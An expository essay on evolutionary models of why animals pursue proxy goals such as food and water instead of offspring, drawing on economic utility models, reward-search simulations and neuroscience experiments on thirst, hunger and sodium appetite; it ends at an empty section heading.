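A bird with a fixed set point for fat can do well without knowing what the fat is for. Animals that learn and plan also seek food and warmth for their own sake, and people often do so at the expense of having children. Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in a preliminary draft, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, that birth rates fell as incomes rose in modern times. These other goals are puzzling because an animal that knew exactly how each action would affect its offspring would seem to need only the goal of having as many offspring as possible. It would eat, drink and keep warm because these lead to offspring, and any other goal could only distract it.

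Economists have argued that selection gives animals goals other than offspring because animals have limited information. An animal has very few births to learn from, its estimates are often faulty, and one lifetime is too short for it to discover some of the facts that matter to its offspring.

Many of their models are based on the principal-agent problem. In its usual form, the owner of a firm (the principal) designs a contract for a manager (the agent) who knows more about the firm's daily running. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, credit Ken Binmore with comparing natural selection to the owner and the animal to the manager. The animal can see where food is today, while the survival of its ancestors reflects how food affected offspring over many generations. The utility function corresponds to the contract. This is a metaphor for a process in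 which animals with better utility functions leave more descendants. Rayo and Robson say they do not model that process.

### Why births teach an animal too little

When food supplies change, an animal that can adjust how it forages can have more offspring than one with a fixed habit. Suppose the number of its offspring is √a + √b, where a is the fruit it gathers and b the insects. In a full day it could gather either 4 units of fruit or 1 unit of insects. It does best to spend 80 per cent of its time on fruit, which gives about 2.24 offspring. If fruit and insects then swap in abundance, an animal that still spends 80 per cent of its time on fruit gets only 1.79, while one that switches to 20 per cent still gets 2.24. Robson and Robalino set out a general version with many foods and many places to look for them. If the effect of diet on offspring is stable but the places where food is found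 are not, selection can favour animals whose utility function matches the effect of diet and who choose where to look and for how long.

This explains why an animal might have a utility function and not just fixed habits, but not why the function should be about food rather than offspring. The animal could instead count its offspring and learn which diet produced more.

The trouble with counting offspring is that the numbers are so small. In Robson and Robalino's example, option A gives 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and 1 offspring otherwise, and option B gives 2 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise. An animal that tries each option once, keeps the one that did better and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on A with probability:

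4/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 2/3

An animal that experiments to find the better option chooses wrongly a third of the time. To be right 95 per cent of the time, it would have to try each option twelve times. Few animals could make that many trials, because in a population of steady size an asexual parent leaves one surviving offspring on average. An animal born with a preference for the better option, A, averages 1.67 offspring from its final choice, compared with 1.56 for the animal that experimented.

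An inborn preference for A works only if A has been the better option for many generations. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, modelled choice between new options as a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between gambles whose odds it does not know. If the agent's utilities are based on the offspring it can expect, it can get the best long-run result with a simple rule that involves no beliefs about probabilities. Under this rule, as described in Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the agent tries two gambles in turn and keeps a running total of the difference in utility. Once the difference passes a preset size, the agent stays with the gamble that is ahead.

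*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) applies this to food. Robson's agents have to learn from experience which foods are most useful where they live. If they got utility only from descendants, they would have too small a sample to learn from. Getting utility from certain nutrients eases the problem. An animal that needs twelve trials of each option can get them from meals within days.

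Robson also proved a converse, that any rule that gives the best result whatever the odds must behave as if it used exactly this utility function. The result covers only as-if maximisation, so the rule need not actually use the function.

### A liking that corrects a faulty estimate

Samuelson and Swinkels model an animal with a different weakness. It can estimate its chances, but it uses the same rule to turn evidence into estimates in every situation, even though some evidence is more reliable than other evidence.

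The animal comes across some food. If it eats, it succeeds, meaning that it lives long enough to reproduce, with probability p. If it leaves the food, it succeeds with probability q. The true gain from eating is Δ = p − q, which may be negative because eating can be dangerous. The animal's estimate of this gain is d. Success has a utility of 1, and the act of eating has a utility of y, which is the animal's liking for eating. It therefore eats if:

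y + d > 0

An animal that cared only about success would have y = 0 and would eat whenever its estimate was positive.

To find the best y, consider what a small change in it would do. The change affects only decisions at the point of indifference, where d = −y. If eating would truly help on average in those cases, a slightly stronger liking would tip the animal into eating and raise its success. If eating would do harm on average, a weaker liking would be better. At the best y, neither change helps, so the true expected gain at the point of indifference is zero:

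E[Δ | d = −y] = 0

Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the true expected gain never falls as the animal's estimate rises. Without this assumption, the condition could hold at a bad value of y as well as at a good one.

If the true expected gain is a straight line, a + bd, the condition becomes a − by = 0, so y = a/b. If the animal's estimates are correct, a = 0 and b = 1, so the best liking is zero. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the best liking is 0.2. Without this liking, the animal would refuse food whenever its estimate was between −0.2 and 0, even though the true expected gain in that range is positive.

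This liking depends on how the animal misjudges food when a liking can change what it does, not on how good food is on average or how much the animal misjudges it on average. Suppose the animal's estimates are usually around 0.6, and the true gain is then around 0.4. The animal usually overestimates the food, but it should still have a positive liking for eating, because it is too pessimistic in the cases where a liking can change what it does.

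The best liking also grows as the animal's estimates become less informative. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, it is 1. This is enough to outweigh any estimate, because eating cannot lower the probability of success by more than 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking is an example. People can resist blinking for only a few seconds, presumably because their ancestors seldom had reliable evidence that they should not blink.

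One example shows how much a liking can contribute. The animal observes p exactly, and p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. q is always 1/3, but the animal's evidence about it is worthless, and its estimate of q is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. When the animal estimates the gain as d, the true expected gain is 1/6 + d/2, so the best liking is 1/3. This raises the animal's success rate from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. If it knew q, it would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time, so the liking recovers less than half of the success the animal loses by not knowing q.

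Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust an animal's tastes more easily than it can improve its estimates. Small mutations can easily make an animal like carrots a little more or a little less, however complicated the path from carrots to offspring. An inborn understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require many more changes. Their result also holds if selection picks the best possible rule for forming estimates, provided the animal has to use that one rule in many kinds of situation. They admit that a single rule for everything is unrealistic, but the weaker assumption that animals lack a separate rule tailored to each situation is more plausible.

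In this model, a liking makes up only for what the animal fails to understand. An animal that likes sex needs a separate liking for courtship only if it does not know that courtship leads to sex. The model therefore predicts more goal proxies in animals that understand less about consequences, although testing this would require an independent measure of understanding.

### Likings that depend on what was not chosen

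An animal's errors about food in front of it probably differ from its errors about food it still has to hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels compare the two cases in another example. The chance of success without eating is always 1/2, but the animal has no useful evidence about it. The animal does observe the exact chance of success with eating, which averages 9/16 in both cases.

| | Food that must be hunted | Food in view |
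|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with eating | Anywhere from 1/8 to 1 | Anywhere from 3/8 to 3/4 |
| Best push toward eating | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Hunts vary more, so a hunt that looks like a bad idea is more likely to be one. The animal's own judgement should therefore influence hunting more, and the push toward eating should be weaker there.

If the animal cannot have separate likings for the two kinds of meal, its liking for each can be 1/8. Adding a penalty of 1/4 for leaving food in view uneaten makes eating that food better than leaving it by 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8, as required.

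The utility of going hungry now depends on whether food was available. An animal that resists food in view ends up 1/4 worse off, by its own standards, than one that never saw any, even if their bodies are in the same state. No utility function defined only over bodily states can represent this. The theorist would have to count "hungry beside food" and "hungry with no food in sight" as different outcomes, much as "an apple" and "the last apple" were different for the polite guest. The distinction is testable, because an experimenter can control whether food is visible and see whether the animal gives something up to avoid seeing it. Samuelson and Swinkels compare the penalty to temptation. Someone who is certain to keep to a diet may still go out of their way to avoid rich food.

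The direction of the effect depends heavily on details. In a variant where selection favours discouraging the animal from eating, the same reasoning gives a bonus rather than a penalty for leaving food in view. In another, the best utility function intervenes only in the hunt, even though the animal has the better information about it. The model is therefore good at explaining why preferences might depend on unchosen options, but predicting how they do so requires knowing what evidence the animal's ancestors had.

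Samuelson and Swinkels' account of fear depends less on such details. They imagine a swamp full of poisonous snakes, where each visit carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise harmless, and a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 eaters and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than visiting the swamp once, but survivors learn to avoid the mushroom. Visitors to the swamp get no such warning, and a thousand visits each would kill about 63 per cent of them. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore more useful than an inborn fear of mushrooms.

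### Combining inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson consider an animal that reasons without error but lacks some of the facts. They divide what matters to its offspring into two signals. The first signal, s, represents features of the world that stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the energy value of fatty food. The animal does not know s, but s has shaped its utility function. The second, t, is what the animal observes around it, such as the strength of its prey.

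If the animal knew both signals, a utility function for offspring alone would be best. Rayo and Robson reject this possibility for people, who are not born knowing that a mate's immune system affects their children's health, though mates with compatible immune systems do seem to smell good to them. The utility function could also depend on t as well as s and give a 1 only to the right action in each situation, like the earlier construction with ones and zeros. The animal would then be an automaton with a list of instructions. Rayo and Robson think this is unrealistic because people constantly draw inferences and change their choices accordingly. They accept that utility depends partly on local conditions, since a cold drink is pleasant when the body is too warm.

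That leaves an animal that knows only t and has a utility function shaped only by s. Rayo and Robson show that a function of the following form can still make it choose as if it knew both:

U = y + a(x, s)

In their notation, y is the number of offspring, x is the animal's action, and a(x, s) is an added taste for certain actions.

A worked case shows how this is possible. Let x be the amount of fat an animal stores and σ the amount that would be best, both measured from the usual level for its species. Offspring fall off with the square of the error, so apart from a constant:

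y = −½(x − σ)²

Suppose σ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each signal equals σ plus independent noise, also with variance 1, and s = 3. Because the loss is squared, the best action is to store an amount equal to the expected value of σ given the signals the animal knows. This is t/2 if the animal knows only t, and (s + t)/3 = (3 + t)/3 if it knows both signals.

| Local signal t | Choice of an animal that wants only offspring | Best choice given both signals |
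|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4 |

The added taste has to close the gap in every row, although it cannot depend on t. To find it, take any amount x and ask which local signal would make x the right choice. The answer is t = 3x − 3. An animal that observes this signal puts the best amount at (3x − 3)/2, so it expects one further small unit of fat to change its offspring at the rate:

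(3x − 3)/2 − x = 0.5x − 1.5

For the animal to stop at x, the taste has to cancel this exactly. Its slope must therefore be 1.5 − 0.5x, which gives:

a = 1.5x − 0.25x²

To check the result, set the slope of the animal's whole expected utility to zero:

(t/2 − x) + (1.5 − 0.5x) = 0

This gives x = (3 + t)/3, the best choice for every t.

Apart from a constant, the added taste equals −0.25(x − 3)², which has the same form as the squared-deviation function of a homeostatic animal with a set point of 3. Here, having that set point is how an animal with incomplete information leaves the most offspring. The animal does not move all the way to 3, because it also takes account of the evidence in front of it. The squared form follows from assuming squared losses and normally distributed signals, so this is not a general proof that selection produces set points.

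The set point also differs from 1.5, the best guess based on s alone. The animal's own beliefs already pull it toward the usual level of 0, and the taste has to offset this. As in Samuelson and Swinkels' model, the taste depends on what the animal already takes into account.

The strength of the taste depends on which signal is more reliable. If the variance of the noise in s fell to 1/4, the taste would become −(x − 3)², four times as strong. If the variance of the noise in t fell to 1/4 instead, the taste would weaken to −0.1(x − 3)². An anecdote from Rayo and Robson illustrates why the strength of a fear need not match the size of a danger. A hiker on Baffin Island worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous in total because there are so many to cross. There is rarely a good reason to approach a polar bear, whatever the local circumstances,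 but there are often good reasons to cross a river.

With this taste, the animal acts against its own estimate of what is good for its offspring. When t = 0, it believes the usual amount of fat is best but stores one unit more. The extra unit lowers its expected number of offspring by 0.5 according to its own beliefs, but raises that number by 0.5 given both signals.

The general theorem relies on several assumptions.

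- The state of the world and each of the two signals can be written as a single number, and higher signals make higher states more likely.
- Offspring vary smoothly with the animal's actions, and each action has diminishing returns.
- A higher state makes more of every action worthwhile.
- Doing more of one action never makes another less worthwhile.

The last assumption is a serious limitation for a theory of appetite. Two foods that supply the same nutrient violate it, because eating one reduces the benefit of eating the other. In such cases the theorem no longer guarantees that a separate taste for each action is enough, though it does not show that tastes would fail.

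Rayo and Robson briefly extend the model to an animal that can watch another animal choose. The other's choice reveals something about what it observed, so selection can favour a taste for copying it. In their example, where the two animals' signals are equally reliable, the weight on the other's choice rises from one half toward one as the inherited information becomes more precise. They connect this with experiments that Michael Cook and Susan Mineka published in 1989, in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey but were much harder to teach to fear flowers this way. The model fits this result but came more than twenty years later, so the experiments were not a test of it.

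### Simulated learners with different rewards

The animals in these proofs make the best use of whatever beliefs they have. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked instead what rewards would help a simulated animal that has to learn by trial and error within a limited life. They defined and measured the animal's fitness separately from the reward it learned from, then searched for the reward function that led to the highest average fitness.

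One of their simulated worlds was a grid of 36 squares, with barriers, food in one corner and water in another. The animal gained a unit of fitness for every time step in which it was not hungry, and eating satisfied it for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The food and water changed places from one life to the next, so each animal had to learn where they were. A life lasted 75,000 steps.

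Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Some were based purely on fitness, with one reward for being fed and another for being hungry. Many of the others led to higher fitness than the best of these. All the functions that did better penalised thirst in a hungry animal, although thirst did not directly affect fitness. The best gave a reward of −0.05 to an animal that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry.

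The difference of 0.04 was close to ideal, and performance fell quickly on either side of it. Some animals with a stronger reward for relieving thirst spent much more time free of thirst but ate too little. The small penalty probably helped because it rewarded the animal as soon as it drank. An animal rewarded only for food had to learn that going to the water would let it eat again later.

However, the best function gave a higher reward for being fed and thirsty than for being fed and not thirsty, so it was not a simple measure of need. Singh and colleagues set these states aside because they were so rare, which also means that selection would have had little influence on the rewards for them.

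A further simulation produced something like play. The world contained two boxes, and to get food the animal had to open a closed box and eat the prey inside at the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than standing hungry. Animals with this reward practised on the empty boxes and collected food at nearly their full rate as soon as it appeared. Animals rewarded only for fitness had no reason to practise, so they had to learn after the food arrived. They also tended to wait beside one box, while the animals with the best reward function ran back and forth and ate from both.

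Part of this result is true by definition. Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the best reward function can never do worse than a reward based on fitness, because the search includes fitness-based rewards. The informative findings are that it did better, and which extra rewards made the difference. These findings apply to animals with limited time to learn. The learning method would eventually find the best behaviour for any reward it was given, so a very long life would reduce the need for extra rewards. The researchers found the rewards by testing a list of candidates, without mutation or inheritance, so the simulations show which rewards selection would favour but not whether evolution would produce them.

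### Vromen's objections

Vromen, a philosopher of economics, criticised Robson for assuming much of what he set out to explain. Vromen accepts that Robson may be right but thinks the arguments do not establish it.

Robson offers no evidence that human ancestors faced anything like a choice between two slot machines, or that they competed with automata whose every choice was fixed in advance. If these rivals never existed, an advantage over them cannot explain how a trait evolved. This objection is weaker against Samuelson and Swinkels, who compare animals that differ only in how much they like a food, a kind of variation that is easy to believe. But their model still depends on assumptions about what ancestral animals could estimate and how accurately, and they support these mainly with plausible examples.

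Vromen also argues that the bandit model presupposes intelligence, because keeping a running total over many trials requires a good memory. He proposes a simpler rule, under which an animal stays with an option if its last result was satisfying enough and switches otherwise. If 2 offspring count as satisfying in Robson and Robalino's example, this animal leaves A after a third of its tries and B after two-thirds. It therefore never stops switching, and in the long run it chooses A only two-thirds of the time. The utilities are the same as before, so the better result under Robson's rule depends on memory as well. Vromen concludes that Robson meant to explain an advantage of having utilities but has explained an advantage of intelligence.

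The conclusion is partly fair. A utility function is useful only to an animal that can act on it, and Robson's model assumes the animal already has utilities. But the simulations by Singh and colleagues hold the animal's ability to learn constant and vary only its rewards, and the rewards make a large difference. This supports the claim that the choice of goals itself matters, at least for an animal that already learns from reward.

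In a 2002 paper, Robson had also argued that utilities require less brain tissue. An animal choosing among 20 foods needs 20 utilities, but it would need 190 instructions to cover every pair. Vromen replies that inborn responses need not work by pairs, and that comparing utilities takes effort each time, whereas Robson counts that effort only once. Without measurements of the resources brains use for each task, neither can show which method needs less.

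The most damaging objection to the idea of a common scale is that Robson considers only two kinds of animal, the automaton and the flexible maximiser. Evolutionary psychologists, along with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, who study simple rules of thumb, propose a third kind. It has many specialised mechanisms that respond to different conditions, such as signs of a predator or of a cheating partner. Its behaviour is flexible because different mechanisms switch on in different circumstances. These mechanisms may produce the animal's preferences, which may change during its life, so the preferences would not be fixed inputs to its decisions. None of the models discussed here compares a single utility function with a set of specialised mechanisms, so none shows that selection would favour the single function.

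Finally, Vromen argues that an automaton with perfectly chosen instructions would also satisfy Robson's converse result. Robson and Robalino now distinguish "representational" utility, the as-if kind, from "substantive" utility, which is measurable brain activity. They use neuroscience to argue for substantive utility, in effect conceding that the evolutionary argument alone cannot establish it.

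### Expected utility over proxies

All of these models except Robson's converse assume that the animal maximises expected utility, or learns to maximise reward, and derive what it should value, which in each case includes things other than offspring. An animal can therefore satisfy all four axioms, and have exactly the utility function that selection favours, without choosing the action that it expects to produce the most offspring. Biologists who found that an animal was not maximising its expected offspring by its own estimates would not have shown that it failed to maximise utility, or that selection had failed to maximise fitness.

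This partly supports the defender in the forum debate, who suggested that proxies are how an organism implements an expectation of utility. The proxies do carry information about consequences that the animal cannot work out for itself. But in these models they are goals within the utility function, not estimates like the taste of food in the learning model. Rayo and Robson's utility function still includes offspring, so it explains why an animal would have additional goals better than why an animal would have no concern for offspring. In their model, an animal has no such concern only in the limit where its own information is worthless. Robson's argument from small samples explains such animals more naturally.

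A goal and an estimate lead to different behaviour once the animal learns s, the information it was missing. An animal that wanted only offspring would use s to improve its estimate, and at t = 0 it would store one unit of fat, the correct amount. An animal with the inherited taste already stored one unit without knowing s. If it learns s but keeps the taste, it counts the same information twice and stores 1.67 units.

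## Experiments that separate the bodily signal from the bodily need

When an animal drinks, water wets its mouth at once and dilutes its blood some minutes later. Watching the animal can't show which of the two makes it drink again and which makes it stop, because the second nearly always follows the first. Experimenters can separate them by putting water straight into the stomach through a tube, which dilutes the blood without wetting the mouth. They can also let the animal drink but keep the water from reaching its blood, a method called sham drinking.

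### Water by mouth and water by tube

Keramati and Gutkin describe experiments that David McFarland published in 1969. He taught thirsty birds to peck a green key for drinking water, then disconnected it and added a yellow key. For one group, pecking the yellow key brought water to the mouth. For the other, it sent the same amount of water through a tube into the stomach. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The birds that got water by mouth pecked the yellow key more and more, then slowed down as they made up their water deficit. The birds with the tube never took up pecking the yellow key, although it would have relieved their thirst just as well.

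McFarland also split the water between the two routes in different proportions for different groups of birds. All the groups stopped pecking after receiving about the same total amount. Water in the mouth therefore reinforced pecking, but the birds stopped when enough water had reached the body.

The learning model reproduces both results because it calculates reward from K̂, the sensory estimate, which is zero for water the animal never tastes. When half of each portion goes through the tube, the simulated animal learns to expect half a unit per peck, although its body receives a full unit. It pecks more slowly but stops at the same total. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real animals will also reach satiety faster when more of the water comes by mouth.

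A similar experiment on mice included brain measurements. Augustine (2019), in *Neural architecture underlying thirst regulation*, found that water-deprived mice did not learn to press a lever that sent water into their stomachs, even though the water relieved their thirst. It quietened the neurons that drive drinking, and the mice then drank much less. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain area involved in reward, rose quickly when the mice drank water. It rose just as much when they drank salt water of the same concentration as body fluids, which does not dilute the blood. Water, salt water or air put directly into the stomach had no effect on dopamine release.

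Augustine then activated neurons that quench thirst, without giving the mice anything to drink. The mice lost much of their interest in water, but dopamine in the nucleus accumbens did not rise, and their lever pressing gave no sign of a reward either. This result is hard to reconcile with Hull's theory that reducing a drive is rewarding, because the mice's drive had fallen, judging by how much they drank.

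### Relief that comes too late for a lever

Relief may teach an animal nothing, or it may come too late for the animal to connect it with a peck or a lever press, since many other things happen in the ten minutes before water reaches the blood. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, distinguished these possibilities by giving mice a flavour to learn about instead of a lever.

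Grove and colleagues gave mice two liquids with different flavours, one at a time. Each lick of one liquid triggered an infusion of an equal volume of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other triggered an infusion of an equal volume of salt solution. Both liquids wetted the mouth equally, but only the one paired with water left the mouse better hydrated. After three one-hour training sessions on consecutive days, the researchers offered the mice both flavours without infusions, and the mice strongly preferred the flavour that had been paired with water.

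An animal can therefore learn from relief if it has a taste to associate with the relief. A choice between two bottles shows only a relative preference, so the mice may have learned to avoid the dehydrating flavour as much as to like the hydrating one. In either case, they learned from a bodily change that came well after the taste.

Recordings of midbrain dopamine neurons suggest how they could do this. Grove and colleagues gave thirsty mice a water bottle for five minutes. About 22 per cent of the neurons became active in time with the licking. Roughly ten minutes after the mice started to drink, when the bottle was already gone, 39 per cent of the neurons showed a second wave of activity. This wave did not appear after the mice drank a similar amount of strong salt water. Infusing water into the stomach, without any drinking, produced it after about 14 minutes. Many dopamine neurons became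 more active after injections that diluted the blood and less active after injections that concentrated it. Reducing blood volume or pressure had much less effect.

The late activity was necessary for learning. In a further experiment, the mice had only ten minutes to drink in each session, and Grove and colleagues silenced the dopamine neurons only for the rest of the hour. These mice did not learn to prefer the hydrating flavour, whereas control mice did.

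The results of the two dopamine studies are mostly consistent. Grove and colleagues also found that water in the gut did not release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, but they found that it did in several other areas that receive input from midbrain dopamine neurons. The results differ for one of these areas, the dorsal striatum, where Augustine saw no response to infused water. This may be because the researchers recorded for different lengths of time, as the response to rehydration starts slowly.

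Animals seem to connect flavours with delayed effects unusually easily. Carter (2025) describes conditioned taste aversion, in which an animal avoids a new flavour because illness followed it after a delay, although most other kinds of learning require the two events to come close together. This bias is useful because a change in an animal's body is more likely to come from something it swallowed than from something it pecked. McFarland's result therefore shows only that relief does not directly reinforce an arbitrary action. Relief still acts indirectly, by adjusting the value of a taste, which in turn reinforces the action.

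### Sweetness and calories

The corresponding experiments on food use sweeteners and infusions. Saccharin is rewarding but injected food is not, and Keramati and Gutkin add that food put into the stomach sometimes isn't rewarding either. These results could suggest that taste is the only signal.

More recent work on sham feeding indicates that the mouth provides more than one signal. *The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, San Francisco, reports experiments on rats that could taste and swallow without the usual feedback from the stomach onward. Signals from the mouth helped to end a meal, but they depended on detecting calories, not just sweetness. Some of the evidence suggests that SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose into cells, is involved. If it is, different cues in the mouth would control attraction and satiety, so a rat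 could find saccharin attractive without being filled by it.

Nutrients that bypass the mouth also affect the reward system. Grove and colleagues infused 1.2 kilocalories of liquid food, about a moderate meal for a mouse, into the stomach. About 10 per cent of the dopamine neurons became active during the infusion and 13 per cent afterwards, when most of the nutrients had passed into the blood. How strongly a neuron responded to food did not predict how strongly it responded to water at the same stage. The infusion released the most dopamine in the basolateral amygdala, where earlier researchers had blocked flavour learning with drugs or by damaging the tissue.

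Grove and colleagues based their experiment with flavoured water on older studies in which animals learned to prefer flavours paired with infused nutrients. Those studies show that nutrients in the gut can reinforce a flavour even though the infusion has no taste, so taste is not the whole signal. In the learning model, taste supplies the estimate for the present mouthful, and nutrients that arrive later can change the estimate for the next one.

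Such correction should eventually make saccharin unattractive. Suppose an animal first estimates that a mouthful will reduce its food deficit by 3 units, and after each meal corrects its estimate by 40 per cent of the error. Since the true reduction is zero, the estimate falls to 1.8, then 1.08, then about 0.65. If a hungry animal kept working for saccharin at the same rate however many times it failed to reduce the deficit, its liking for sweetness would be better described as a goal in its own right than as an estimate of food value. It would then resemble the inherited tastes in the economists' models.

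### Salt that changes from bad to good

Rats with normal sodium levels avoid strong salt solutions, but they drink them eagerly after a diuretic or the removal of their adrenal glands makes them lose sodium. This reversal makes salt a good way to test whether an animal has to try something again before it can value it differently.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes an experiment in which rats learned a cue for salt and then lost sodium. The researchers presented the cue again before the rats had tasted salt while short of sodium, to test whether the cue could become attractive when the rats had only ever experienced salt as something their bodies did not need.

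Older experiments by Fudim and by Rescorla and Freberg used a taste as the cue, mixing a sour or bitter flavour with salt. When the rats later became short of sodium, they sought out and drank the sour or bitter liquid without salt in it, even though they had never tasted salt while depleted. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that rats also work harder for salt when they are depleted, even if they have never been depleted before.

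An animal that stored only how good or bad the salt had been could not do this. Suppose repeated unpleasant tastes have given the cue a value of −5. Losing sodium gives the rat no new experience of salt, so the stored value would still be −5 at the first test and the rat would avoid the cue. Multiplying the stored value by the level of deprivation, as some older models do, would predict even stronger avoidance, because −5 × 3 is −15.

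The rat could value the cue correctly by storing what the cue predicts and comparing it with what the body needs now. Suppose the cue predicts 3 units of sodium, drive is the square of the deviation from the set point, and reward is the reduction in drive. For a rat at its set point, the sodium would raise drive from 0 to 9, a reward of −9. For a rat 4 units short, it would lower drive from 16 to 1, a reward of 15. The cue's value would therefore change from negative to positive when the rat became short of sodium, even if the rat had learned nothing new about the cue.

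A circuit that made anything associated with saltiness more attractive when sodium was low would produce this behaviour without the rat having to reason about its sodium. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that bodily state affects learned cues much as it affects the rewards themselves. Water, for example, tastes better to a thirsty person. Whatever the mechanism, it has to combine information about the present need with a memory of which substance the cue goes with.

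The forecast still depends on taste, so it can be wrong when a different substance tastes like sodium. Duriez and colleagues describe a ten-minute test in which sodium-depleted rats could drink sodium chloride or potassium chloride. Potassium chloride made up only about a tenth of what they drank. But rats that have never had lithium chloride drink it as readily as sodium chloride, even though lithium can't replace the missing sodium. They probably do this because the taste fibres that respond to sodium also respond to lithium.

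The dopamine response also depends on taste. In sodium-depleted rats, a strong salt solution on the tongue produces a brief dopamine response that depends on the animal's sodium balance. Applying amiloride, a drug that blocks sodium channels, to the tongue abolishes this response. The drug changes neither the rat's need for sodium nor the amount in the solution, so the response must depend on detecting sodium in the mouth.

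Duriez and colleagues fitted the learning model to these results. Their simulated rats treated lithium and sodium alike, but this adds little evidence for the model because the researchers gave both salts the same initial estimate. They set that estimate above zero because the first taste of sodium already produces a dopamine response, so at least part of the forecast for salt seems inborn. An inborn forecast makes sense if a rat that first runs short of sodium has little time to learn by trial and error what would help.

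Experience can still alter the appetite for salt. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, found that drinking salt solution for 24 hours changed rats' later preference for salt, but 24 hours of dehydration or of eating salty food did not. This suggests the rats learned something about the drink and were not only reacting to excess salt or a lack of water.

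The dopamine response can't be treated as the value on which the rat acts. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the responses of midbrain dopamine neurons to salt and sugar depended on sodium balance. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect the appetite for salt, although it did affect water drinking. Shutting down the nucleus accumbens as a whole reduced the motivation for salt. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* summarises other experiments in which stimulating midbrain dopamine neurons made sodium-depleted mice take less sodium, when they should have taken more if more dopamine simply meant more value.

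Need also affects the response to water. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* reports a large, fast rise in dopamine when thirsty mice received water and a much smaller one in mice that had already drunk enough. Grove and colleagues reproduced this effect by activating thirst neurons in mice that were not thirsty. These mice drank voraciously when they had water. When they had none, the activation barely affected their dopamine neurons, but it increased those neurons' response to a later infusion of water. Activating hunger neurons did the same for infused food. Thirst and hunger therefore seem to set how strongly the brain responds to relief, which is roughly how need enters the learning model.

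### Neurons that change before the blood does

Hunger neurons change their activity even earlier in a meal than thirst neurons do. UCSF's *New Understanding of Thirst Emerges from Brain Study* (2016) reports that hunger neurons shut off when an animal sees and smells food, before it eats. Thirst neurons also anticipate the effects of food, but they turn on instead of off. According to *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis*, they quickly become active when an animal eats, and most mammals adjust how much they drink to how much they eat.

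In a Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Zachary Knight describes a pattern shared by hunger and thirst. A very fast signal from the mouth or throat provides an estimate of how much the animal has taken in or is about to take in. After a couple of minutes, a slower signal from the gut confirms whether what the animal consumed contained calories or water.

For thirst, Augustine traced the two signals to separate groups of inhibitory neurons in mice. One group, in the median preoptic nucleus, responds to gulping any liquid but not to eating solids, and its activity starts and stops with drinking. The other group, in the subfornical organ next to the thirst neurons it inhibits, becomes active toward the end of a bout of drinking and stays active for several minutes. Water infused into the stomach activates this second group, but salt water as concentrated as body fluids does not.

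The two groups explain why drinks differ in their effects on thirst neurons. Fresh water quietens these neurons through a signal from the mouth, then keeps them quiet through a second signal from the gut. Salt water at body concentration also quietens them at first, but the effect soon wears off because the second signal never comes. When Augustine silenced the neurons that respond to the gut, the mice drank more water but no more salt water. Silencing the gulping neurons made the mice drink more of liquids that do not dilute the blood. The first signal thus seems to guard against drinking too much of any liquid, and the second distinguishes drinks that hydrate from those that do not.

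Sham drinking shows that water passing through the mouth can quiet thirst neurons by itself. Liu and colleagues found that the neurons stayed quiet for tens of minutes after sham drinking stopped, and that licking or swallowing alone did not produce this effect. The effect of salt water in Augustine's mice was much shorter, possibly because salt water drunk normally reaches the gut, where signals can contradict the forecast, whereas sham drinking provides little to contradict it.

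Ryan reports older experiments in which animals with an opening in the oesophagus or stomach drank far more than they needed, and many went on until they appeared tired. This seems to conflict with the finding that water in the mouth quenches thirst, but the two are compatible if the quenching is temporary and weakens when relief repeatedly fails to follow. Liu and colleagues observed this weakening, and the San Francisco dissertation reports it in rats. An animal whose blood remained concentrated would then drink again each time the effect of the last drink faded.

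Ryan also describes experiments that delivered water to sham-drinking animals by other routes. Water put into the intestine reduced drinking, and more water reduced it further, but the animals did not stop completely. Water infused into a vein also reduced drinking, but by less than one would expect if only the state of the blood mattered. McFarland's finding that only the total amount of water matters therefore probably holds only for water that reaches the stomach. Full satiety seems to require signals from the mouth, the gut and the blood together.

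Learning can change the forecast in both directions. Liu and colleagues found that experience with strong salt water altered how thirst neurons responded to drinking. Correction can also be quick, and Grove and colleagues tested strong salt water only on mice that had never drunk it because one experience can be enough to make a mouse avoid it. Both findings support the view that the signal from the mouth is an estimate rather than a fixed reflex.

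### Average relief and expected utility

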